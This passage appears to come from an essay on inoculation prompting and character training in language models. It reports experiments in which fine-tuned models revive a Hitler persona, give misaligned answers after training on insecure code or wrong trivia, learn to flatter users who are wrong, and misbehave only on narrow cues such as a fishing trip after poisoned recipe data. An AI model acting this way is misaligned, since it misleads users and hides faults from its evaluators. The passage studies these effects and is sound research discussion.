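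They then repeated the training ten times with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without this prompt at test time, four of the ten models never called themselves Hitler, three did so in at most 1% of replies, and in one the inoculation failed. With the prompt, the successfully inoculated models called themselves Hitler in close to 100% of replies, far above the original 31%. They also often did so under the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Like a ban on a word, this instruction has to name what it forbids, and naming the trait seems to have been enough to bring it back.

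The results vary a lot. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it in 90% of replies. With a different inoculation prompt, which asked for answers that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, the persona returned only when the wording was very similar.

Innocent prompts can have the same effect. When a model had been inoculated against the side effects of training on insecure code, a system prompt calling it "maximally truth-seeking" made some of its answers misaligned. Tan and colleagues had already seen this with the prompt "You write secure code". The same prompts didn't have this effect on models that had not been trained on the insecure code.

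Training a model on answers it has written itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, can reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When GPT-4.1 had written the wrong answers itself, the inoculation prompt later led it to give misaligned replies to unrelated questions about 12% of the time, compared with 22% when another model had written them. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt had no effect. Self-written answers did not help with Qwen3-32B. Including reasoning traces in the training examples also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

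### What developers ask for

Companies publish documents that describe the character they want to train. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", and explains the rules it contains. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out such rules itself and to act well where no rule fits. When it announced the document, the company wrote that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". It had previously trained Claude with a list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways".

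OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In a summary of one updated version, OpenAI describes the model's default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and says it can be adapted. Warmth here is part of a style, which a user can reasonably want to change. Anthropic's aim of good judgment concerns character in a stricter sense, because a model that had good judgment would not drop it on request.

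These documents state what the companies want, but they aren't evidence that explaining a value works better than dictating it. Some evidence suggests that the reason given for a behaviour affects what a model learns from it. When users in the training examples ask for insecure code to teach a class about security, the model learns from the same code as it would without that reason, but shows almost no misalignment in ordinary tests. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question also mentioned preparing a class. So the reason limited the bad behaviour mostly to situations that resembled the training. This experiment is about excusing bad behaviour. An equally careful comparison for good values would train one model on the values alone and another on the values with reasons.

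### Is training only a stronger instruction?

One could object that training has the same problem as asking for a trait. Maiya and colleagues told a large model to play a character and trained small models to copy the performance. On this view, the small models are still following the instruction, which is now stored in their parameters, where no user can delete it.

One reply is that a trained model shows a trait such as warmth even when nothing in the conversation requests it, so the warmth can't be compliance with a request. The developer did aim at the trait, but that aim isn't the model's own. Elster's egoist fails to make real friends because he has the ulterior motive himself. Similarly, a child whose parents raised her to be generous can still give generously.

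Inoculation is a better argument that training is more than a stronger instruction. Adding an explicit request for a trait to the training examples makes the trait weaker once the request is gone, because the model learns to show the trait when asked. Maiya and colleagues removed the request from the examples, and the model learned to show the trait without one. Training on the same behaviour can thus teach a model to show a trait either on request or by default, depending on whether the examples include the request.

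Part of the objection still holds, because developers can reward only what they can observe. In one of the datasets that Wichers and colleagues used, the model praises users for correct answers to maths problems. The users in the dataset are always right, so a model trained on it also learns to agree with users who are wrong. Someone who tried to train warmth this way would get flattery. Training, like prompting, can therefore produce the display of a trait instead of the trait itself.

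A trained default can also depend on cues the developer never intended. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer who checked the model's character only with ordinary questions would have missed the misalignment.
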